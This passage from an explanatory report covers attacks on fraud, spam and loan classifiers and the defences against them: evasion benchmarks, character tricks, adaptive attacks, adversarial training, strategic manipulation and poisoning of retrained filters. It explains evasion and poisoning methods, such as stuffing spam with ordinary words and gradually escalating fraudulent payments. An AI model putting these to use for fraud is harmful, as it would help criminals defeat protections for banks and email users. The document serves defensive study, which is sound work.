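A random ranking of the Lending Club loans would score about 0.20, because a fifth of them are bad. The attack lowered the score to 0.105, about as low as it can go, by ranking almost every bad loan below almost every good one. To do that, it probably had to make good loans look worse as well as bad loans look better. Real borrowers would only try to look better, so they would probably do less damage.

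Filtering is still an unsound method despite these limitations. With the same model, data and limit on changes, the result was 3.7 in one case and 2,832.3 in the other.

### Comparing defences

Zeng and colleagues then compared three defences: adversarial training (training on attacked examples with their correct labels), clipping (pulling extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average) and the ensemble. The table gives PR-AUC. The attack followed the rules on every dataset except CCFD, which has none.

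| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training helped on the first three datasets. Clipping had no effect on the loan data and made the model worse on the payment data. The attack moves each value by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely produces anything extreme enough to clip. Most of the clipped values were already unusual before the attack, and an unusually large payment may be a useful sign of fraud.

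The ensemble did badly on the first three datasets and best on CCFD, where the small number of frauds makes any ranking unreliable. Its low scores are also hard to interpret because CAPGD needs gradients, which decision trees don't have, and the researchers don't explain how they attacked an ensemble that contains trees.

The result for adversarial training on the loan data looks too good. The adversarially trained model scored 0.316 under attack, slightly higher than the standard model scored when it was not attacked. The researchers had used the same attack, with the same limit on changes, for training and testing. Carlini and colleagues warn against this because a model can adapt to one attack and remain vulnerable to others.

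Niewzwaag and colleagues checked for this by training models on one kind of attack and testing them on several. The table shows how their neural network performed on Lending Club loans against a standard gradient attack and against random noise, which pushes some fields to their extremes and swaps some categories.

| Training | Test records | Defaults caught | Good loans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
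| Ordinary | Unaltered | 77.3% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary | Gradient attack | 69.7% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary | Random noise | 74.8% | 20.5% |
| On the gradient attack | Unaltered | 71.3% | 13.5% |
| On the gradient attack | Gradient attack | 88.8% | 13.5% |
| On the gradient attack | Random noise | 69.2% | 16.5% |

After training on the gradient attack, the model caught 88.8% of defaults disguised by the attack but only 71.3% of undisguised ones. The researchers explain that the attack shifts the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Since the attack was applied only to defaults, the shift identified them. An applicant who exaggerated by some other amount would not produce that shift. The training brought no overall benefit against random noise, since the model flagged fewer good loans but also caught fewer defaults. The same pattern appeared in data from Prosper, another lending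 platform.

A defence can also ruin a model's ordinary performance. In TabularBench, adversarial training raised one loan model's recall under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%. But it cut a second model's recall without any attack from 66.4% to 15.6%, though that model had previously had the highest recall under attack, at 54%. A third model stopped catching bad loans altogether. A tester who reported only the successful models, or only the results under attack, would hide these failures.

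### Attacking with knowledge of the defence

Testing a defence against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence, gives a better idea of how long it will last than testing it against old attacks. Suppose a mail provider starts removing invisible characters from messages and then tests its filter on old spam that contains them. The filter will do well, but a spammer who notices the change will switch to look-alike letters or put the text in an image, neither of which the test covered.

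Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have long done. A firm can keep a small secret, such as a new random number for each input, if it can easily replace the secret and attackers can't work it out from queries. The design is much harder to keep secret or to replace. Former employees and vendors know it, and patient attackers can infer parts of it.

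Some defences disrupt the usual gradient-based attacks but leave the model's weaknesses in place. For example, one neural-network design keeps the largest few values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input change the output abruptly. Gradients then give an attack program no useful direction, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker can look for them by trying changes and watching the score, or by finding inputs that fool a similar model without the defence and trying them on the defended one. Testers should therefore include at least one attack that uses no gradients. If it succeeds where a gradient attack fails, the defence is probably only hiding the model's weaknesses.

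Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Almost all of the defences had already faced some form of adaptive attack, but the team got past all thirteen, usually with simpler attacks than the original researchers had tried. Many of those researchers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Defences for language models have since failed in the same way, including many that had at first appeared to stop nearly every attack.

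These defences were mostly for images, and their attackers had full access to the model, which few fraudsters have. The results still show that a team's tests of its own work with standard tools are unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs tailoring to the defence. AI systems that write and revise code can now probably do some of that tailoring, but a firm still needs to give someone the job of breaking the defence, preferably someone who didn't build it.

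A tester of a fraud system should attack every step between the input and the decision, including fixed rules and any software that cleans the text. For example, if a bank clips extreme values, it should expect a thief who knows this to stay inside the limits.

### Measuring at the threshold in use

PR-AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a firm uses only one. Suppose a bank blocks payments that score above 75. An attack that lowers a fraudulent payment's score from 95 to 80 worsens the ranking, but the bank still blocks the payment. A drop from 76 to 74 may barely affect the ranking, yet it lets the payment through. FraudBench reports how much PR-AUC falls but not how much recall a bank would lose at its own threshold.

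The attack program needs the real threshold too, or it may stop too early, as the programs used on the German loan model did.

The tester should fix the threshold before seeing the test results. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list tuning it on the test data among ten common mistakes. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the ten in every one. Another mistake is to split old and new cases at random between training and test data, so that the model learns from frauds that happened after those it has to catch. FraudBench splits its data at random, which may make its models look better than they would be in use. A third mistake is to rely on a measure such as a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate and so hides how many alarms are false when bad cases are rare.

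A report also has to combine the results of several attacks. Suppose one attack gets 30 of 100 frauds past the classifier and a second gets 20 others past it. The average success rate is 25%, and the better attack reaches 30%. A fraudster who can try both gets 50 through, so 50% is the figure that matters if attempts take little money or effort.

AURORA, an open-source testing tool, would give the two lower figures. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes how AURORA runs five attacks and reports an average result and a worst case based on the most effective attack for each goal. The tool gives less weight to altered records that are implausibly far from the original. However, its definition of an invalid record covers only categories, so a loan with an impossible instalment could count in full. The researchers tested the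 tool on network intrusion data, not on fraud.

Simple checks can reveal a broken test. Allowing larger changes should never make an attack less successful. If the attacker may change everything, the success rate should reach 100%, because the attacker could copy an honest record, so a lower rate means the attack has a bug.

### What a credible test report contains

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be useless. A report that lacks several of the following, though, gives a reader little reason to trust its conclusion:

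- a description of the attacker, including what they know, how many attempts they get and, where possible, what each change costs them in money
- the fields the attacker could change and the rules for a valid record, with confirmation that the live system enforces those rules
- the number of bad cases in the test, their dates relative to the training data, and how much the results varied between runs
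- recall and the false positive rate without an attack, at the threshold in use
- the same two rates under each attack that followed the rules, and the share of bad cases that at least one attack got through
- the attacks used and their settings, including one that played no part in training and one that somebody designed to beat this particular defence
- the parts of the system that the test left out, such as identity checks or human review

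## Choosing inputs and checks that are costly to fake

When a classifier fails an evasion test, changing its inputs may help more than changing the model. If a spam filter uses the text displayed on the screen instead of the message's code, a spammer can hide a word from it only by hiding the word from the victim too. But some attackers write a new message in ordinary words, so its text contains little evidence of an attack. To catch them, a firm needs evidence that takes money or time to fake, such as a long account history or a checked identity.

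### Cleaning the text

After finding invisible characters in millions of loan emails, Microsoft advised defenders to "normalize before you match", which means converting text to a standard form before applying any rule or model to it. In the five-word filter, removing an invisible character from "funding" brings back the word's +2.0.

Deleting every character in the suspicious range is too crude, for the same reason that Microsoft's first search rule was. The Welsh flag emoji consists of a black flag, invisible tag characters that spell "gbwls", and a closing tag. Deleting all tag characters turns it, and the flags of England and Scotland, into a plain black flag. Deleting other invisible characters can do more harm, because Persian and several Indian scripts use them to control how letters join. Deletion also destroys evidence, since an invisible character inside "funding" is a strong sign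 of spam. To avoid these problems, a filter can deliver the message unchanged and clean a copy for the classifier. It can then use the number of characters removed as a separate feature, ignoring those that belong to a complete flag.

Look-alike letters need a different repair, a table that maps each one to the letter it imitates. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested such a table on nine detectors of AI-written text, which are vulnerable to many of the same character tricks as spam filters. They removed invisible characters, replaced look-alikes using 47 pairs, and converted the remaining characters to a standard form. This cleaning fully restored all nine detectors' performance on text with invisible characters. One detector had wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written documents containing these characters, and flagged 1.0% after cleaning.

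A much longer table worked less well. Unicode's full list of look-alikes undid 98% of the substitutions, compared with 62% for the short table, but it also changed 15% of the unaltered documents. Four of the nine detectors then flagged more human writing than before. The full list maps many characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital "I" can become a lowercase "l". A mail provider with Russian customers has a bigger problem, because replacing every Cyrillic letter would garble legitimate Russian mail. Replacing letters only in words that mix alphabets would probably do less damage.

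Phishers can also split a word by putting formatting code between its letters. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) points out that a filter then has to reconstruct the visible text from the code. The same study found long, invisible strings of random characters in 58 emails, 15% of its sample.

Some products apparently skip even basic text cleaning. The three messaging apps that Salman and colleagues tested caught between 78.5% and 89.6% of unaltered spam, but only 42.6% to 46.3% of spam containing invisible characters. The researchers reported this to the developers six months before publication and received no reply.

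Cleaning the text cannot undo a change of wording. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the share of AI-written text that one detector caught fell from 74% to 30%. That probably overstates the danger to a spam filter, because this detector judges how predictable the words are. The detection rates of the two detectors trained on labelled examples, as most spam filters are, fell from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%.

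### Reading the picture

A filter can also create an image of the message as it would appear on screen and extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR). Microsoft says its email filter can do this.

*VBSF* (Hossary and Tomasin, 2025) compared six simple classifiers on the code of emails and on text read from their images. Using the text instead of the code raised accuracy from 80% to 96% for a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and from 94% to 96% for naive Bayes. One classifier stayed at 96%. A combined system that also used the email's overall look was 98.3% accurate.

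The test provides little evidence about resistance to attack, because the researchers added spam tricks to only a few of their 7,809 emails. Most of the emails came from public collections about two decades old. The published false positive rate of 1.2% may also be too low. The accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that each is a share of all emails. In that case, the system flagged about 2.3% of legitimate emails as spam.

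OCR can itself be attacked. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) scattered accent marks over the letters of online comments, ran images of the comments through OCR, and passed the resulting text to a classifier of abusive language. With up to five marks per comment, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 31.8%. But for each of twelve accented sentences, at least 80% of 194 human readers correctly judged whether it was abusive.

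The attack program tried 32 candidates in each of ten rounds and used the classifier's score to choose between them. A spammer who learns only whether a message arrived would find this harder. The study also didn't test whether readers would trust a bank whose emails had stray accents. Removing the added marks before drawing the text stops the attack, but it can change the meaning in languages that need them, so this too should be done on a copy of the message.

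| Trick | Removing invisible characters | Replacing look-alikes | Reading the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character inside "funding" | works | no effect | works |
| Cyrillic letter inside "funding" | no effect | works | works |
| Hidden newsletter text | no effect | no effect | works |
| Offer inside a picture | no effect | no effect | works |
| Accents scattered over the letters | no effect | no effect | often fails |
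| "Financing" instead of "funding" | no effect | no effect | no effect |

### Encoders that tolerate misspelling

A firm can use a model that handles altered words without repairing the text first. Google built an encoder, RETVec, that works from a word's spelling instead of looking the word up in a fixed vocabulary.

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder that takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, for a total of 384. A small neural network compresses these digits into 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages and on misspelt copies of them, so that a word and its misspellings get similar numbers. A classifier that uses the encoder should therefore receive similar input for "fundlng" and "funding".

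Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved the Gmail spam classifier's detection rate by 38% and cut its false positive rate by 19.4%. According to Bursztein and colleagues, the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one missed, which raised recall by only about 0.51 percentage points. This implies that the number missed per million spam emails fell from about 13,400 to 8,300. The researchers held the false positive rate at 0.80% in that comparison, so the 19.4% reduction probably comes from a separate measurement.

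These results are now three years old and compare RETVec only with the component it replaced. In a separate test on a small news classifier, attacks that altered characters still succeeded 44.8% of the time with RETVec, compared with 71.3% with a common alternative. Boucher and colleagues found that accent marks cut the score of CANINE, another Google encoder that works from characters, from 67.6 to 5.0 on a question-answering test.

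Filters with an ordinary vocabulary still have the problem RETVec addressed. In the 2026 tests by Salman and colleagues, a spam filter built on the language model BERT caught 99.0% of unaltered spam and 94.9% of spam with invisible characters, but only 41.3% of spam with look-alike letters.

### Signals beyond the message

Content is the easiest thing for an attacker to change. Evidence about the sender costs more to fake, so relying on it makes fraud less profitable, but every such signal also counts against some honest people.

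| Signal | How an attacker fakes or buys it | Honest people it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rewrites the message | Lenders and others who write about money |
| Account age | Opens accounts early and waits, or takes over an old one | New customers and new businesses |
| Sender authentication | Registers a domain, or sends through a reputable platform | Small organisations with badly configured mail |
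| Device history | Imitates the victim's device or infects it | People with a new or shared phone |
| Links between accounts | Uses separate devices, cards and addresses | Families and colleagues who share them |
| Identity check | Uses stolen documents or pays someone to front the account | People without the right documents |

Account age can be very informative. Reuters reported in December 2025 that, according to a 2022 internal Meta analysis, 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. But blocking every new advertiser would have kept the other 30% from ever starting. Meta says it routinely disables the bad accounts, some on the day they open.

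An old account can mislead people as well as software. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* describes a Canadian air force recruiter who lost control of her Facebook account in October 2024. The hijacker used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam to her friends. A former colleague, who believed he was talking to someone he trusted, lost C$40,000. The account's age and friendships were genuine, so they would have made it look safe. A sudden change, such as a new device followed by an unusual burst of investment posts, would have been a better signal.

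Sender authentication confirms that the owner of a domain authorised an email, but not that the owner is honest. A fraudster can authenticate a domain registered that morning. The loan spammers went further and exploited the good reputation of the marketing platform ActiveCampaign.

Links between accounts helped to expose the campaign. Its operators spread their mail over hundreds of domains, which they could replace cheaply, but reused a small set of account numbers on the platform. In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the campaign's volume also came from a single block of network addresses. Those addresses belonged to the platform, so a provider that blocked them would also have stopped mail from honest businesses. Such links are better for grouping suspicious accounts than for deciding whether any one account is malicious.

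### What advertiser verification achieved

Identity checks are meant to make a ban last. An advertiser that Meta has banned can return with a new email address or phone number if nobody checks who they are. If Meta requires identity documents, they also need a new identity.

Few countries require these checks for all advertisers, but Taiwan and Singapore do. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts in such countries by as much as 29%, according to the documents Reuters saw in December. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported much larger falls.

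| | Meta's tests | Taiwan's ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Up to 29% | 96% and 94% |
| Adverts counted | Scam adverts | Investment scams (96%) and impersonation (94%) |
| Period | Immediately after verification | About a year |
| Measures in place | Verification | Verification, fines, a government AI scanner, a public reporting portal and partnerships with firms |

The figures can't be compared directly. Meta tried to isolate the effect of verification, and 29% was its best result. The ministry measured two kinds of scam after several changes at once, and scammers may have moved to other kinds, such as fake job offers. Regulators also threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam advert, and its staff calculated that the total could exceed its profits in Taiwan. Both sources have an interest in the answer, since Meta wanted to avoid the cost of verification and the ministry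 was reporting on its own policy.

Neither figure measures the worldwide effect. Many scammers advertise in several countries, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the adverts more often in the advertiser's other target countries. An internal document from March 2025 acknowledged that both the harm and the revenue moved to those countries. If all the blocked adverts ran elsewhere, a 29% fall in Taiwan would not reduce the worldwide total. Meta's staff concluded that verification had to be global to avoid this.

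Verification also fails to stop some scammers. One Meta analysis found that verified advertisers still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. On its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss could reach about $7.9 billion, nearly four times the cost of the checks. A vendor's price of at least $20 per advertiser is small for a large company but significant for a shop with a $50 advertising budget.

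### Choosing a response

Most of these signals are too weak to justify blocking anyone, but a firm has other options. It can delay an action, ask for proof or pass the case to a person. Blocking costs less than allowing, on average, when the probability of fraud is above:

C / (C + L)

Here C is the cost of blocking an honest case and L is the loss from allowing a fraudulent one. If a wrongly declined payment costs $20 and a missed fraud costs $180, the bank should block any payment with more than a 10% probability of fraud.

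According to the documents in Reuters' November report, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. By this formula, that threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser costs 19 times as much as leaving a scammer active. A platform may set such a high threshold by counting its own lost revenue but not the victims' losses.

Meta charged likely scammers more for adverts when it was less than 95% certain that they were scammers. The company says that in its tests, scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly. Requiring proof of identity could remove more scammers. Suppose Meta gives 1,000 advertisers a 90% probability of being scammers, and 900 of them are. If 20% of the scammers and 95% of the honest advertisers can supply convincing proof, the requirement would remove 720 scammers and 5 honest advertisers.

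| Response | Scammers still advertising | Honest advertisers shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 900 | 0 |
| Charge more | Up to 900, probably with fewer adverts | 0, but all 100 pay more |
| Ask for proof | 180 | 5 |
| Ban | 0 | 100 |

The proof has to be something honest people can easily provide and the attacker can't. A code sent by text message, for example, doesn't stop a thief who has infected the phone or a scammer who has persuaded the customer to pay.

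Delaying a message or payment helps when better evidence is likely to arrive soon. A mail provider that holds the first few messages from a new domain can see whether thousands of similar ones follow, and a bank that holds an unusual transfer gives the customer time to reconsider. But a delayed login code is useless. Salman and colleagues recommend settings that keep false alarms low for one-time codes and bank messages.

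Human review is too expensive to use on every alarm. The payment processor in the earlier example flagged 11,580 of a million payments, and checking them at ten minutes each would take 1,930 hours. Reviewers are most useful where the score is uncertain and a mistake would be expensive.

Adding more models gives little protection if they share a weakness. Salman and colleagues combined seven publicly available spam models and tested them on spam with look-alike letters. Together, the models caught 24.7% of this spam when a majority had to flag a message, 7.9% when all seven had to, and 83.4% when one was enough. However, one of the models flagged 13% of legitimate messages by itself, so the one-vote rule must have flagged at least that many. If 5% of messages were spam, at most 29% of the messages flagged under that rule would be spam. A flag from one model is therefore a reasonable trigger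 for a further check, but a poor reason to block the message.

A firm also has to act on what its later layers detect. Reuters reported in November that, by 2023, Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid complaints a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these complaints. The recruiter estimated that her friends and colleagues had reported her hijacked account more than 100 times before Meta took it down.

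## Training and retraining against attackers who adapt

Inputs that are hard to fake help only if the classifier relies on them. Ordinary training gives a large weight to a feature that separated fraud from honest business in past cases, even if a fraudster could easily change it. A firm can correct for this by training on likely attacks, or by estimating how people will respond to the model and choosing weights that account for those responses. It can also retrain as attackers change their methods, although this gives them a chance to feed the model misleading data.

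### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training chooses a model's parameters, such as the word weights in a spam filter, to minimise the total error on past cases. Adversarial training minimises the error that would remain after every attacker had made the most damaging change they could afford:

minimise over θ: Σ (honest cases) loss(θ, x) + Σ (bad cases) max loss(θ, x′), where cost(x, x′) ≤ B

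Here θ stands for the model's parameters, loss measures the model's error on a case, x is the original input, x′ is an altered version, and B is the attacker's budget. Honest cases stay unchanged because we assume that only attackers alter their inputs.

The five-word filter flags messages that score above 3.2. Suppose that adding a harmless word takes the spammer 1 unit of effort, disguising a word takes 3, and the spammer can spare 2. The best change to "Credit funding approved" is then to add "meeting" and "agenda", which lowers the score from 4.5 to 3.0. Adversarial training might halve the weights of those two words, to −0.4 and −0.35. The altered spam then scores 3.75, and the filter flags it. But a finance department's legitimate message "Meeting agenda: credit funding approved" contains the same five words, so the filter now flags that too.

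With a budget of 3, the spammer could hide "funding" instead. To catch what remains, the filter would have to flag any message containing "credit" and "approved", including many from real banks. If the defender sets the budget too low, some disguised spam gets through, but setting it too high blocks honest mail. Training on attacks can also lower recall on undisguised cases, as it did for Niewzwaag and colleagues' loan model.

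The extra computation comes from the inner maximisation, which must be repeated as the parameters change because the attacker's best change depends on them. If each attack takes ten steps, a bad case needs roughly eleven times the usual computation. This is manageable in fraud detection because bad cases are rare. If they make up 1% of the data, total computation rises by only about 10%. The harder problem is that, for many models, nobody has an efficient way to find the attacker's best change exactly.

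### Adding successful attacks to the training data

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, approximate the worst case with a loop that works with any learning method:

1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. For each bad case, search for the altered version that would serve the attacker best against this classifier.
3. Add each new altered version to the training data, labelled as bad.
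4. Retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2 until the search finds nothing new.

The search picks a feature at random, makes the change that helps the attacker most after allowing for cost, and moves on to another feature. It repeats this from several random starting points in case one leads to a poor result. If it finds no change that gets the case through at an acceptable cost, it leaves the case unchanged.

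When the retraining loop stops, the training data contains the attacker's best response to the final classifier for every bad case. The training error therefore includes errors on those attacks, so the classifier's worst-case error on the same cases can't be higher than its training error. This guarantee covers only attacks that the search can find, and it fails if the firm removes or reweights the added examples, for instance to restore the original balance of good and bad cases.

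In the experiments, the loop usually finished within 5 to 20 rounds. It handled 2,000 word features from the Enron email collection, whereas an earlier, more direct method could handle only 10 to 30 features. Attacks badly degraded the ordinary spam filters when changes were easy to make, but the retrained filters did well however easy the changes were. On images of handwritten digits with no attack, the retrained models were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones. The loan model's lower recall suggests that this may not hold for financial records.

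The spam filters still performed well when the attacker's true costs followed a different formula from the one assumed in training. But the attacker still altered the same word features, so the result is little evidence of how the filters would perform against a language model that rewrites the whole message.

Li and colleagues also replaced the computed attacks with a model of how people had edited spam in the experiments by Ke and colleagues. A filter trained on these simulated edits did better against the participants' real ones, although the test used only ten original emails. The participants' edits did far less damage than the computed attacks. This suggests that training against an ideal attacker may reduce accuracy in order to stop attacks that few people could carry out, although automated tools have since weakened that argument.

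### Pricing the changes in a financial record

The main cost formula in these tests gives the same weight to an equal change in any feature. The tests on Lending Club loans showed that this suits word counts better than financial records. The table compares the limit those tests set for every feature, a tenth of a standard deviation, with a budget of $200.

| Field | Change allowed by the equal limit | Change that $200 buys |
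|---|---|---|
| Stated income, unchecked | $6,200 | Any plausible amount |
| Card balance, from a credit bureau | $2,060 | $200 |

A model trained with the equal limit learns to resist a $2,060 repayment that few fraudsters would make, but remains exposed to applicants who overstate their income by $20,000, which costs them nothing. Cost-aware training sets a separate cost for changing each field and gives the attacker one budget to divide among the changes. A sensible budget is the most that a fraudster could expect to gain, since spending more would make the fraud unprofitable. The attacks used in training must also meet the same rules for valid records as those used in testing, or the model will learn to recognise loans that could not exist.

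### When honest applicants respond too

People who are not criminals also change their behaviour to get a loan or a higher search ranking. Computer scientists call the problem of classifying people who adapt in this way "strategic classification", and Hardt and colleagues published an early analysis of it in 2016.

In the simplest version, acceptance is worth 1 to each person, and raising a feature by one unit costs c. Someone d units below the threshold will raise the feature to reach it if cd is less than 1, so everyone within 1/c of the threshold moves up to it, and the classifier accepts people it was meant to reject. The firm can restore the original sorting by raising the threshold by 1/c.

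Suppose a lender accepts applicants with at least 600 points, a loan is worth $100 to each of them, and a point costs $2 to gain. Applicants whose true score is 550 or more will find it worthwhile to reach 600. If the lender raises the threshold to 650, only those whose true score is 600 or more will find it worthwhile to qualify. But someone with 610 points, whom the lender always wanted to accept, now has to spend $80 to gain another 40. If 1,000 good applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 650, they spend about $50,000 in total, and the lender accepts the same people it would have accepted at 600 if nobody had gamed the rule.

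This remedy depends on everyone paying the same amount to raise their score. If fraudsters can gain a point for $1, they can move up 100 points, so the lender would need a threshold of 700 to keep out those below 600. Honest applicants between 600 and 650 could not afford to reach it. No threshold on this feature sorts both groups correctly, so the lender needs another feature that fraudsters can't change so cheaply.

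Hardt and colleagues showed that, with many features and arbitrary costs, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable in general. They also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps that judge applicants partly by how they use their phones. Borrowers can learn what the apps reward. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rules over several months, then taken $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

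*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested whether a model could allow for manipulation in advance. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented them from offering real loans, so the app paid people according to its predictions about them.

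In the first of the experiment's two main stages, the app paid participants to change one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each call they received in a week. Weeks without an incentive served as a baseline. To imitate what people might learn over time, the researchers held focus groups on the easiest ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with every participant, according to the study's 2020 version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

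From the responses, the researchers estimated what each behaviour cost to change. Their model assumes that the cost rises with the square of the change. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and c measures how costly the behaviour is to change, a person gains most by moving from the natural level x to:

x′ = x + β/c

Under a standard model trained to recognise high earners, people lost 0.395 cents for each text they sent and gained 0.625 cents for each call they made. Given estimated costs of 0.035 for texts and 0.480 for calls, the formula predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts but make only 1.3 more calls.

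The robust model was fitted to predict well after these changes. It cut the deduction for sent texts to 0.107 cents, dropped received texts, and kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.542 cents. If everyone had changed their behaviour by the same amount, the model could have adjusted its starting payment, much as the lender raised its threshold. But some people found manipulation about twice as easy as others, so a low number of texts no longer meant the same thing for everyone.

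In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for instance, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned them to the standard or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it with a payment calculator. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in payments across all characteristics tested.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
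|---|---|---|
| Baseline weeks, without manipulation | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time would limit the rise to 9.3%. The robust rule performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when secret. Its advantage over the standard rule under disclosure was statistically significant across all the characteristics together, but not for income alone. Under secrecy, the difference between the two rules could have been due to chance.

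Participants seem to have had little idea how to game the rule while it was secret. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% after disclosure. A fraudster who patiently tested the rule with 30 SIM cards would presumably do better than the participants.

Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so the experiment shows how manipulation affects a weak prediction. The payments were similar in size to typical app loans, but the participants were ordinary phone owners who had agreed to take part, and the app's rules used at most three behaviours each. The experiment is therefore better evidence about borrowers who adjust their habits than about organised fraud.

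Few firms could pay their customers to reveal what manipulation costs them, but a survey may be a partial substitute. In the study's 2026 online appendix, the researchers estimated these costs from answers to hypothetical questions. For income, their model predicted that a disclosed rule based on the survey would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. For intelligence, the model predicted no improvement from using the survey.

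### Why retraining may never settle

Most firms wait for behaviour to change and then retrain. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features, one of which predicted well but was easy to manipulate. The table gives the average squared error.

| Rule | On the data used to train it | After people respond |
|---|---|---|
| First standard rule | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
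| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Retrained 1,001 times | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Robust rule | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first rule relies on the easy feature, so people manipulate it. Retraining shifts the weight to the other features, people stop manipulating the easy one, and it looks reliable again in the next round. The naive Bayes filter in the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues went through the same cycle with spammers' words. The researchers chose the example's numbers to illustrate the problem, and in other simulations retraining settles. But the example shows how misleading a test on recent data can be, since each standard rule looked far better than the robust one until people responded to it.

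### Poisoning the training data

A second weakness of retraining is that attackers supply some of the data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that attackers may need to supply only a little. The paper's target was SpamBayes, an open-source filter that an organisation might retrain every week on the mail it receives.

The attacker sent emails stuffed with ordinary words, and the organisation correctly labelled them as spam. The filter then learned to associate those words with spam. SpamBayes scores a word by comparing how often it appears in each kind of mail:

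score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the training data has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 5 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones, giving it a score of 0.20. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails containing the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.84. The score of a common word that appears in 500 spam messages and 2,000 legitimate ones would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. SpamBayes also adjusts the scores of rare words, which this example ignores. The attack therefore does most damage to messages with unusual words, such as names and technical terms.

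Attack emails containing 90,000 common words from online discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up 1% of the training messages. A user who loses that much mail will probably turn the filter off and see all the spam. But when the attack emails made up 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined, so a limit on length would have exposed them.

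A more selective version of this attack is harder to notice. A contractor could send spam containing a competitor's name and products, so that the filter later hides the competitor's bid. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target message and sent 300 emails, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 messages tested.

Real spammers have tried to poison filters through user reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammer groups reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein doesn't give the number of reports or say how far they affected the filter. Attackers also use feedback against honest businesses. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app.

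A bank fraud that nobody notices may enter the training data as an honest payment, even though thieves can't label their own payments. Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), simulated a thief who exploited this over two months. The thief began with payments that resembled the victim's own, waited for the bank to accept them and retrain, then raised the amounts and repeated the process. Even with the most cautious strategy, the thief aimed to raise amounts by 75% a round, within limits, which would turn €200 into €1,072 after three rounds.

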